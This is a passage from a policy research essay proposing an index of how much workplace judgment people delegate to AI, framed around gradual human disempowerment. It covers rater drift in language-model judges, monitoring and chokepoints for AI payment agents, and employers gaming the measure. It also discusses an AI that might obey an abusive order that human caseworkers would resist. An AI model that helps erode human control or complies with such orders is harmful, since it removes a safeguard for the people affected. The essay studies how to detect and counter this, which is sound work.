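The first column ranges from almost nothing to nearly a fifth, so a statement like "5.2% of judgment has passed to AI" would mean very little. But the increase caused by nominal approval is large in every row, between 35 and 44 points. An index like this is more trustworthy for detecting big changes than for measuring how much judgment AI exercises in a given year.

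A simpler method would avoid multiplying ratings. Researchers could count a task as consequential if it scores above 0.5 for both judgment and stakes, then calculate what share of the time spent on such tasks has passed to AI. In the example, the result would be 0% before the nominal approvals and 47% after them. The result would depend on the cut-off, and tasks just above and below it would be treated completely differently. Publishing this version alongside the main index would show whether a change depended on how the index was calculated. Mouchel and colleagues similarly recommend that exposure indices report their main numbers under plausible alternatives.

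### Decisions that nobody used to make

AI can also make decisions that no employee made before. Suppose the agency starts using AI to recheck every existing claim each month and suspend payments that look suspicious. The agency never had enough staff to do this, so the task has no entry in the base year and its weight is zero. The index therefore stays at 5.2%, even though AI now decides whose payments to suspend.

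Researchers could add the task by estimating how many people it would have taken. If the checks would occupy 20 full-time caseworkers and are rated 0.6 for judgment and 0.8 for stakes, they add 9.6 (20 × 0.6 × 0.8) to both the numerator and denominator, and the index rises to 28.3%. People now make a smaller share of the agency's decisions, as in relative disempowerment, even though no one has given up a decision.

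The estimate of human labour is the weak point. If the checks would have occupied 200 caseworkers, the index would be 77.6%. No agency would have hired 200 people for the job, so it is unclear what that number represents. Reporting such decisions separately, with a count of how many AI makes and whom they affect, would be more useful than including them in the same total.

### Splitting a change into its causes

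A single index can rise for reasons that call for different responses. Its publishers should therefore show how much of a change came from delegation within tasks, how much from shifts between occupations, and how much from growth in decisions that AI makes alone.

One method is to start from the first year's figures and change one thing at a time. Suppose the agency's index starts at 5.2% and three things then happen. Human approval becomes nominal in a quarter of the eligibility decisions that caseworkers still handle. The agency expands its finance office from 5 chiefs to 15. AI begins to handle 60% of cases alone, and the calculation keeps those cases at the weight they had when caseworkers handled them. The index rises about 52 points, to 57.6%.

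| Cause | Points added in this order | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation within tasks (nominal approval) | +21 | +14 |
| Shift between occupations (more finance chiefs) | −3 | −5 |
| Growth in AI-only decisions | +34 | +43 |
| Total | +52 | +52 |

The index is an average, so hiring more finance chiefs, who delegate very little of their judgment, lowers it even though nobody has taken a decision back from AI. Without the breakdown, a government might mistake this hiring for a recovery of human control.

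The order of the steps affects the result. If AI takes over 60% of the cases before the approvals become nominal, fewer human approvals remain, so their decline adds fewer points. Averaging over every possible order avoids having to choose one, but it makes the figures harder to explain.

### How a false trend could appear

A new rater can change the index even if nothing has changed at the agency. If an updated language model rated the judgment in every task 0.1 higher, the index would rise from 5.2% to 8.7%. It would rise this much because the work the agency has delegated is records, and the judgment rating for records would double, while the rating for eligibility decisions would rise by only an eighth.

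*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured how scores change when a newer version of a model takes over a rating job. Zhang and Yang had older and newer versions score the same machine learning research proposals under the same instructions, and found that the scores could change in three ways.

Switching to a newer model may move all the scores up or down, and the direction is not predictable. The newer version of Qwen, a Chinese model, scored the proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher than its predecessor, while GPT-5.5 scored them about 0.7 lower than GPT-5.4.

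A model update may also change the order of the scores. In the three pairs of openly available models that Zhang and Yang tested, 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different after the update. Some of this turnover occurred because a model doesn't give exactly the same scores twice, but the update accounted for 12 to 35 percentage points of it. In an index of judgment, a change like this would alter which tasks count as consequential.

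The scores may also bunch together. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific explanation for each one. If a rater gave every task at the welfare agency the same judgment and stakes ratings, the index would equal the share of working time that had passed to AI, so it would rise from 5.2% to 47.6%.

Changes in the data can have similar effects. Anthropic had estimated from 100,000 conversations that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. With a million conversations and the same minimum of 15 conversations per task, the estimate would have been about 5 points, only because many more rare tasks would have passed the minimum. Anthropic raised the minimum to 200 because that reproduced the earlier estimate. An index of judgment would be especially sensitive to such changes, because many of the tasks it most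 needs to cover are rare.

Some changes are real but temporary. The share of Claude.ai conversations in which users handed over a task with minimal back-and-forth rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic concluded that the August figure had overstated how quickly automation was growing, and suggested that new product features might have encouraged more collaborative use afterwards. Anthropic (2026) found another slight increase in collaborative use in February 2026. Someone who extrapolated from the first two figures would have predicted a steep rise in delegation that didn't happen.

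### Keeping the ratings comparable

The simplest protection is to freeze the rubric, the written instructions for rating tasks. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño registered a digital fingerprint of their rubric before the main ratings began, and their software would not run if the file had changed. They also gave the index a version number so that later editions wouldn't silently replace it. However, freezing the rubric doesn't remove differences between raters, and their two models' ratings differed widely under the same instructions.

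Researchers could freeze the rater too, if they used openly available models like those in Mouchel and colleagues' index and kept copies. A frozen model would be better suited to rating judgment and stakes than exposure, because it would lack information about what the latest AI systems can do but could still rate how much discretion a benefit decision requires. Researchers would eventually need to replace it, perhaps because it rated new kinds of work inaccurately.

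Before switching to a new model, researchers could have both models rate a fixed set of tasks. Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 ratings. If the new model's scores bunch together, researchers should not use it. If the order of the tasks changes by more than the model's usual inconsistency, they should rerate the earlier tasks with the new model or keep the old one. If the scores are only higher or lower overall, they can adjust for the difference. The thresholds are provisional. The same model update affected ratings of research proposals and computer code differently, so the fixed set would have to consist of job tasks.

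*Who Drifted* (2026) adds human ratings to such a set and freezes both before monitoring begins, so any change in the model's scores on the set must come from the model. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends including borderline cases and items from several periods, and rerunning the set whenever the model or its version changes. Researchers should decide in advance how much drift they will accept. If they have to revise the set, they should rename it and stop comparing its results with the old ones.

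People's standards for what counts as judgment can also drift. A caseworker who has used AI for five years may no longer think a routine eligibility decision takes judgment. Every year or two, researchers could have experienced workers rate how much judgment a mix of old and new tasks takes, without telling them which are which. If the ratings of the old tasks had fallen, the raters' standards, or at least their view of the work, would have changed.

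None of this would keep the delegated share up to date, because that share describes what happens at work, not what a task description means. It would need large new tests in every period. Suppose caseworkers review 200 borderline cases, half randomly marked "approve" and half "refuse", and approve 75% of the first group and 25% of the second. The 50-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. Using that result as the nominal share would give the index a margin of about 10 points, and reducing the index's margin to 3 points would take roughly 2,400 reviews. Even then, the result might not apply to straightforward cases, where caseworkers may notice bad recommendations more easily.

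## What could such an index be used for, and what would it miss?

An index with a 10-point margin of error can still be useful for some purposes. A researcher who uses it to choose a sector loses a few months if the choice is bad, but a regulator who uses it to fine a bank has to defend the number in court. The table lists five possible uses, starting with the one that needs the least evidence.

| Use | Evidence needed | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed change |
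|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sectors for closer study | Ratings of task descriptions, surveys of AI use | A few months of research | Nobody looks at the sector, perhaps for years |
| Following a trend within a sector | Repeated tests of reviewers, with comparable ratings | A policy for a problem that doesn't exist | Staff lose skills before anyone reacts |
| Triggering an audit | Signs of trouble at one employer, such as very short review times | Staff time at the employer and the auditor | Nominal approvals continue |
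| Triggering a legal duty | A precise definition, tests at that employer and a right to challenge them | Costs for an employer that did nothing wrong | People go without the protection the law promised |
| Estimating society-wide disempowerment | Evidence on politics, ownership and culture as well as work | Governments give up valuable uses of AI for nothing | The loss may be permanent |

Existing data are good enough only for the first use. An audit can also start from fairly weak evidence, because its purpose is to collect better evidence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 public agencies approve most AI decisions only nominally, and an indicator flags 40 of them, along with 95 of the other 950. Auditors visiting all 135 flagged agencies would find a problem at 30% of them, compared with 5% if they chose agencies at random. But if a law imposed a duty on every flagged agency, 70% of those agencies would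 be subject to it by mistake.

Testing each employer directly would help, but some would still be misclassified. Suppose the duty applies where an AI recommendation moves reviewers' approval rate by at least 50 percentage points, and the test uses 200 borderline cases. An employer whose true figure is 45 points would have about a one in five chance of testing above the threshold, and one at 55 points would have about the same chance of testing below it.

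An estimate for the whole of society would be the hardest to act on. Kulveit and colleagues expect that limiting AI's influence will often mean giving up some of the value it could create. Acting on a false alarm would therefore sacrifice that value needlessly, but a change that the index missed might be impossible to undo.

### Payments by AI agents

One early indicator is in official use through the UK AI Security Institute's work with the Bank of England, but it is much narrower than an index of judgment. It tracks public tools that let AI agents make payments. In a summary of the project, Stein reports that the number of servers able to execute payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to over 1,200 a year later.

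This is weak evidence of how much money agents move. Agent tools of every kind were multiplying at a similar rate, and human raters agreed only moderately when checking how payment servers were classified (a kappa of 0.42). But Stein recommends the method for early scanning, to help authorities decide whom to interview and whose usage data to request, and speed matters more than precision for that purpose. A tool connecting agents to wallets at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared on GitHub in January 2025, but surveys of regulated companies had not yet picked up such wallets when Stein compared the methods.

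The indicator is also useful because the authorities that receive it can act. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is responsible for identifying and monitoring systemic risks and acting to reduce them (*Financial Stability Report*, Bank of England, 2026). In April 2026, Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told a parliamentary committee that financial firms did not yet seem to use advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The Financial Policy Committee had nevertheless asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. Breeden's letter mentions collaboration with the institute but not the count of servers, so it doesn't show that the count prompted the request.

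In the June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that people mostly still took recommendations from agents and made the payments themselves, but that companies were working to automate the payments too. Breeden thought that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic". If so, regulators will need to know which actions still get human approval.

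The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has since begun to ask for this kind of information. In October it announced plans for a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). In its November guidance, the FCA expects firms to show how much autonomy their systems have and asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent. The FCA says it will intervene if necessary against anyone who offers regulated services without authorisation (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026).

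Payments may be unusually easy to control. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a post on a blog by Bank of England staff, argues that financial infrastructure offers scalable and reversible chokepoints for monitoring and controlling agents. Hiring decisions and medical diagnoses, by contrast, don't pass through a shared system that an authority could pause.

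Even in payments, nobody has worked out what level of agent activity should cause concern. Stein suggests measuring agents' share of all transactions, how much they cluster in particular markets or time periods, and how similarly they behave. Researchers would then need a model of how such patterns could lead to a crisis, for example if thousands of agents withdrew their users' savings at once.

### Official plans to track AI at work

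American statistical agencies have started to collect data on AI use. In a March 2026 survey, about 55% of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The FAI's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) describes a directive attached to the 2026 federal budget in which Congress calls on the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's economic effects, including job losses.

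Several proposals would go further. Recommendations published by Senator Young's office include adding questions about AI and specific tasks to the household survey behind the monthly jobs report. Senator Kelly's office (2026) describes a bill that would add AI questions to a Census Bureau business survey every quarter for ten years.

The most useful plan for this purpose may be to add questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey, in which people account for everything they did in a day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) invited comments on the plan until September. *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the questions should run for two years from January 2027 and cover housework, education and leisure as well as paid work. The announced topics include whether people use AI and for which tasks, but not who makes the decisions.

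Lawmakers in some American states want employers to report on AI directly. New York's legislature passed a bill in June that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it. A bill described in the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) would also have required employers to disclose how people oversee their AI. Such disclosures would come closer to measuring delegated judgment than questions about AI use, although employers could describe nominal approval as oversight.

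### Influence outside paid work

Even perfect data on work would miss much of what the gradual disempowerment argument covers. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which people still vote, but politicians increasingly ask AI which laws to pass and even what the current law is. An index could in principle cover the politicians, because they hold paid jobs, but not voters who let a chatbot choose their candidate.

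Soldiers are mostly missing too, because O*NET has no task lists for jobs that exist only in the military. This gap is serious because a government that needs soldiers can't badly mistreat the population it recruits from, and because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

Owners can also lose influence without any change in their work. Someone who lets AI pick their investments and vote their shares keeps the income but no longer helps steer the companies. Ownership isn't a secure source of power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution, despite starting from a strong position.

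An index of the judgment people delegate to AI at work would miss what they delegate elsewhere. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American gross domestic product, and people now have AI agents that can shop for them. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) discusses an open letter from four British regulators about personal agents such as Meta's Muse, and points out that people will also use such agents to deal with public services, where the consequences are often profound. A parent whose agent chooses a school has delegated a consequential judgment, but no employer has a record of it.

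Culture is even harder to track through jobs. If most readers switched to AI-written stories while novelists kept writing every word of their own books, the novelists' tasks would still show no delegation.

An index that adds up workers also misses concentrated power. Twelve people vote on American interest rates, while about 301,400 work as loan officers. If both groups had the same ratings and spent the same share of their time on decisions, the twelve would carry 0.004% of the combined weight. The ratings stop at 1, so even the highest possible rating for stakes would barely raise that share.

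Nor can the index show whether the influence that workers lose goes to AI or, as Davidson fears, to a few people.

### When the index and people's influence move apart

A hypothetical country collects $100 billion a year in taxes, $60 billion of it from wages. Over ten years, new companies run almost entirely by AI emerge alongside the old ones, which keep all their staff. Wage taxes stay at $60 billion, but total tax revenue rises to $400 billion, so the share from wages falls from 60% to 15%.

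An index with base-year weights stays flat because nobody has handed a task to AI. But the government now depends much less on its workers and much more on a few companies, and it may start to resemble a rentier state. A separate count of decisions that AI makes alone would pick up the new companies' activity but not their hold over the government.

The index can also rise while people gain influence. In the invented welfare agency, it would rise from 5.2% to 48.2% if AI openly decided half of all claims. Suppose claimants used to wait two months for a decision that depended partly on which caseworker opened the file, and now get an answer with reasons within a day. A caseworker reconsiders any refusal they contest, and the elected council that sets the rules can see the effects of a change within a week and reverse it. Both the claimants and the council then have more control over benefits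 than before.

The caseworkers have less say over claims, and that could matter later. If a future council ordered the agency to refuse claims from districts that had voted against it, 100 caseworkers might stall, whereas the AI might comply. The index correctly registers the loss of this safeguard, but it can't show whether that loss outweighs what the claimants have gained.

### Is a partial indicator still worth having?

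One reply to these objections is that work supports many of the other kinds of influence. Labour has received around 60% of American national income for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Wages give people much of their influence as consumers and taxpayers, and strikes are possible only because employers need workers. If people delegated most of their judgment at work to AI, they would probably lose influence elsewhere too.

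This is a good reason to take a large rise in the index seriously, but a flat index isn't reassuring, as the tax example shows. Kulveit and colleagues also allow that the economy, culture and the state could drift at different rates, so disempowerment might appear elsewhere before it appears at work. A flat index therefore can't rule out disempowerment, and the publishers should say so next to the number. Otherwise a government that wanted to do nothing could quote a flat index as proof that nothing was wrong.

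### What to publish alongside it

Labour's share of national income is the easiest measure to use alongside the index, since statistical offices already publish it. In the tax example it would fall, because wages stay the same while the economy grows. But it wouldn't change if a bank kept paying 200 loan officers to sign whatever its software recommended, whereas an index based on tests would. Labour's share also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so neither measure can replace the other.

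Household income is less useful by itself. If the state replaced people's lost wages with benefits, their income might not fall. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such a policy would give the state economic power over its citizens while reducing its dependence on their taxes. Wages and benefits should therefore be reported separately.

The index could also be paired with a measure of how much of the work people could take back from AI. Banks already have to plan for system failures. In her speech, Breeden asks whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions, as in a Ukrainian programme launched in 2022. She was discussing cyberattacks, but employers could apply the idea to AI by switching off a system for a week and having people make its decisions.

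The welfare agency's 100 caseworkers used to decide 50,000 claims a year. If 60 of them leave and the AI then fails, the remaining 40 can decide about 20,000, or 40%. Another agency might also delegate 60% of its claims, but move its 60 caseworkers to other duties and have them practise deciding claims regularly, so that it could still cover every claim if the AI failed. Both agencies would have the same delegated share, but only the second could readily end the delegation. An exercise to test this should include planted errors, since staff who have lost their skills might decide claims quickly but badly.

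Regulators could also publish how many decisions rely on the largest AI supplier. Britain already has a regime for supervising outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, and it could include AI companies. According to Breeden's letter, the government had not yet designated any supplier but was gathering evidence to do so.

### How employers could game a target

Once penalties or reputations depend on a number, people find ways to change the number without changing what it was supposed to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Kulveit and colleagues similarly expect companies to get around limits on AI, because the more value is lost to a limit, the more companies gain by avoiding it.

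The cheapest way to lower the measured delegated share would be to add signatures. Suppose a bank's software decides 60% of loan applications alone, and officers genuinely decide the rest. In the formula d = a + (1 − a) × n, a is 0.6, n is zero and the delegated share d is 60%. The bank then pays someone to click "approve" on each of the software's decisions, so a falls to zero. If the index counts every sign-off as a human decision, d also falls to zero. If testers measure nominal approval properly, n rises to 0.6 and d stays at 60%.

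Employers would also be tempted to manipulate their results. A bank could coach its loan officers before a test, or have the software recommend an obviously bad loan now and then so that the override rate looked healthy. It could also change "approve loans" to "process loan decisions" in its job descriptions, which might lower the rating for judgment.

Even without deliberate gaming, employers' own reports can be unreliable. Since March 2025, New York's form for announcing mass layoffs has had a box to tick if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. More than 160 companies filed the form in about a year, and none ticked the box. The National Law Review suggests that either AI wasn't causing mass layoffs or employers weren't reporting it. The law doesn't mention the box, so some employers may have thought it was optional or been unsure whether AI had to be the only cause.

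Employers across the United States gave AI as a reason for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total, according to figures compiled by the employment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas and reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). The figures cover a different area and period from New York's forms, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that employers' answers depend on who is asking. A company may want to tell investors that AI is cutting its costs but prefer not to tell a labour department.

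A California law signed in September now requires extra disclosure when AI causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The results should help show whether employers answer more candidly when the law requires them to answer.

An authority could make the index harder to game by having outsiders choose the test cases and dates at random. It could also punish false reports instead of high scores, so that employers would have less to fear from reporting honestly.

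### Who could hold the data?

The organisations with the best data have a strong interest in what the data show. In August, the acting US labour secretary, Keith Sonderling, said, "The government does not have the data," according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). His department has signed data-sharing agreements with technology companies and named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those taking part. It has promised to publish the findings, but if the companies decide which records to share, the findings will cover only those records.

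A national statistical office has less commercial interest, but may be vulnerable to political pressure. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025 and accused her, without evidence, of rigging the jobs figures. Economists across the political spectrum warned that such interference could undermine trust in the data. A government would be at least as tempted to interfere with an index covering its own decisions. The bureau also has trouble collecting data, because fewer people and businesses now respond to its surveys.

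Financial regulators can demand records and act on them, but only within finance. The Bank of England also wants responsible AI adoption to thrive, so some people may doubt that it would publicise unwelcome results.

It would be better to separate measurement from enforcement. American statistical agencies generally promise that nobody will use survey answers for enforcement, and employers would be less frank without that promise. A statistical office with legal protection from ministers could run the random tests and publish trends by sector, while regulators collected their own evidence for audits. AI companies could supply usage records under an agreement that gave them no veto over the findings. Outside researchers would need secure access to the underlying test results so they could recalculate the index and publish their own version if they disagreed with the official one.
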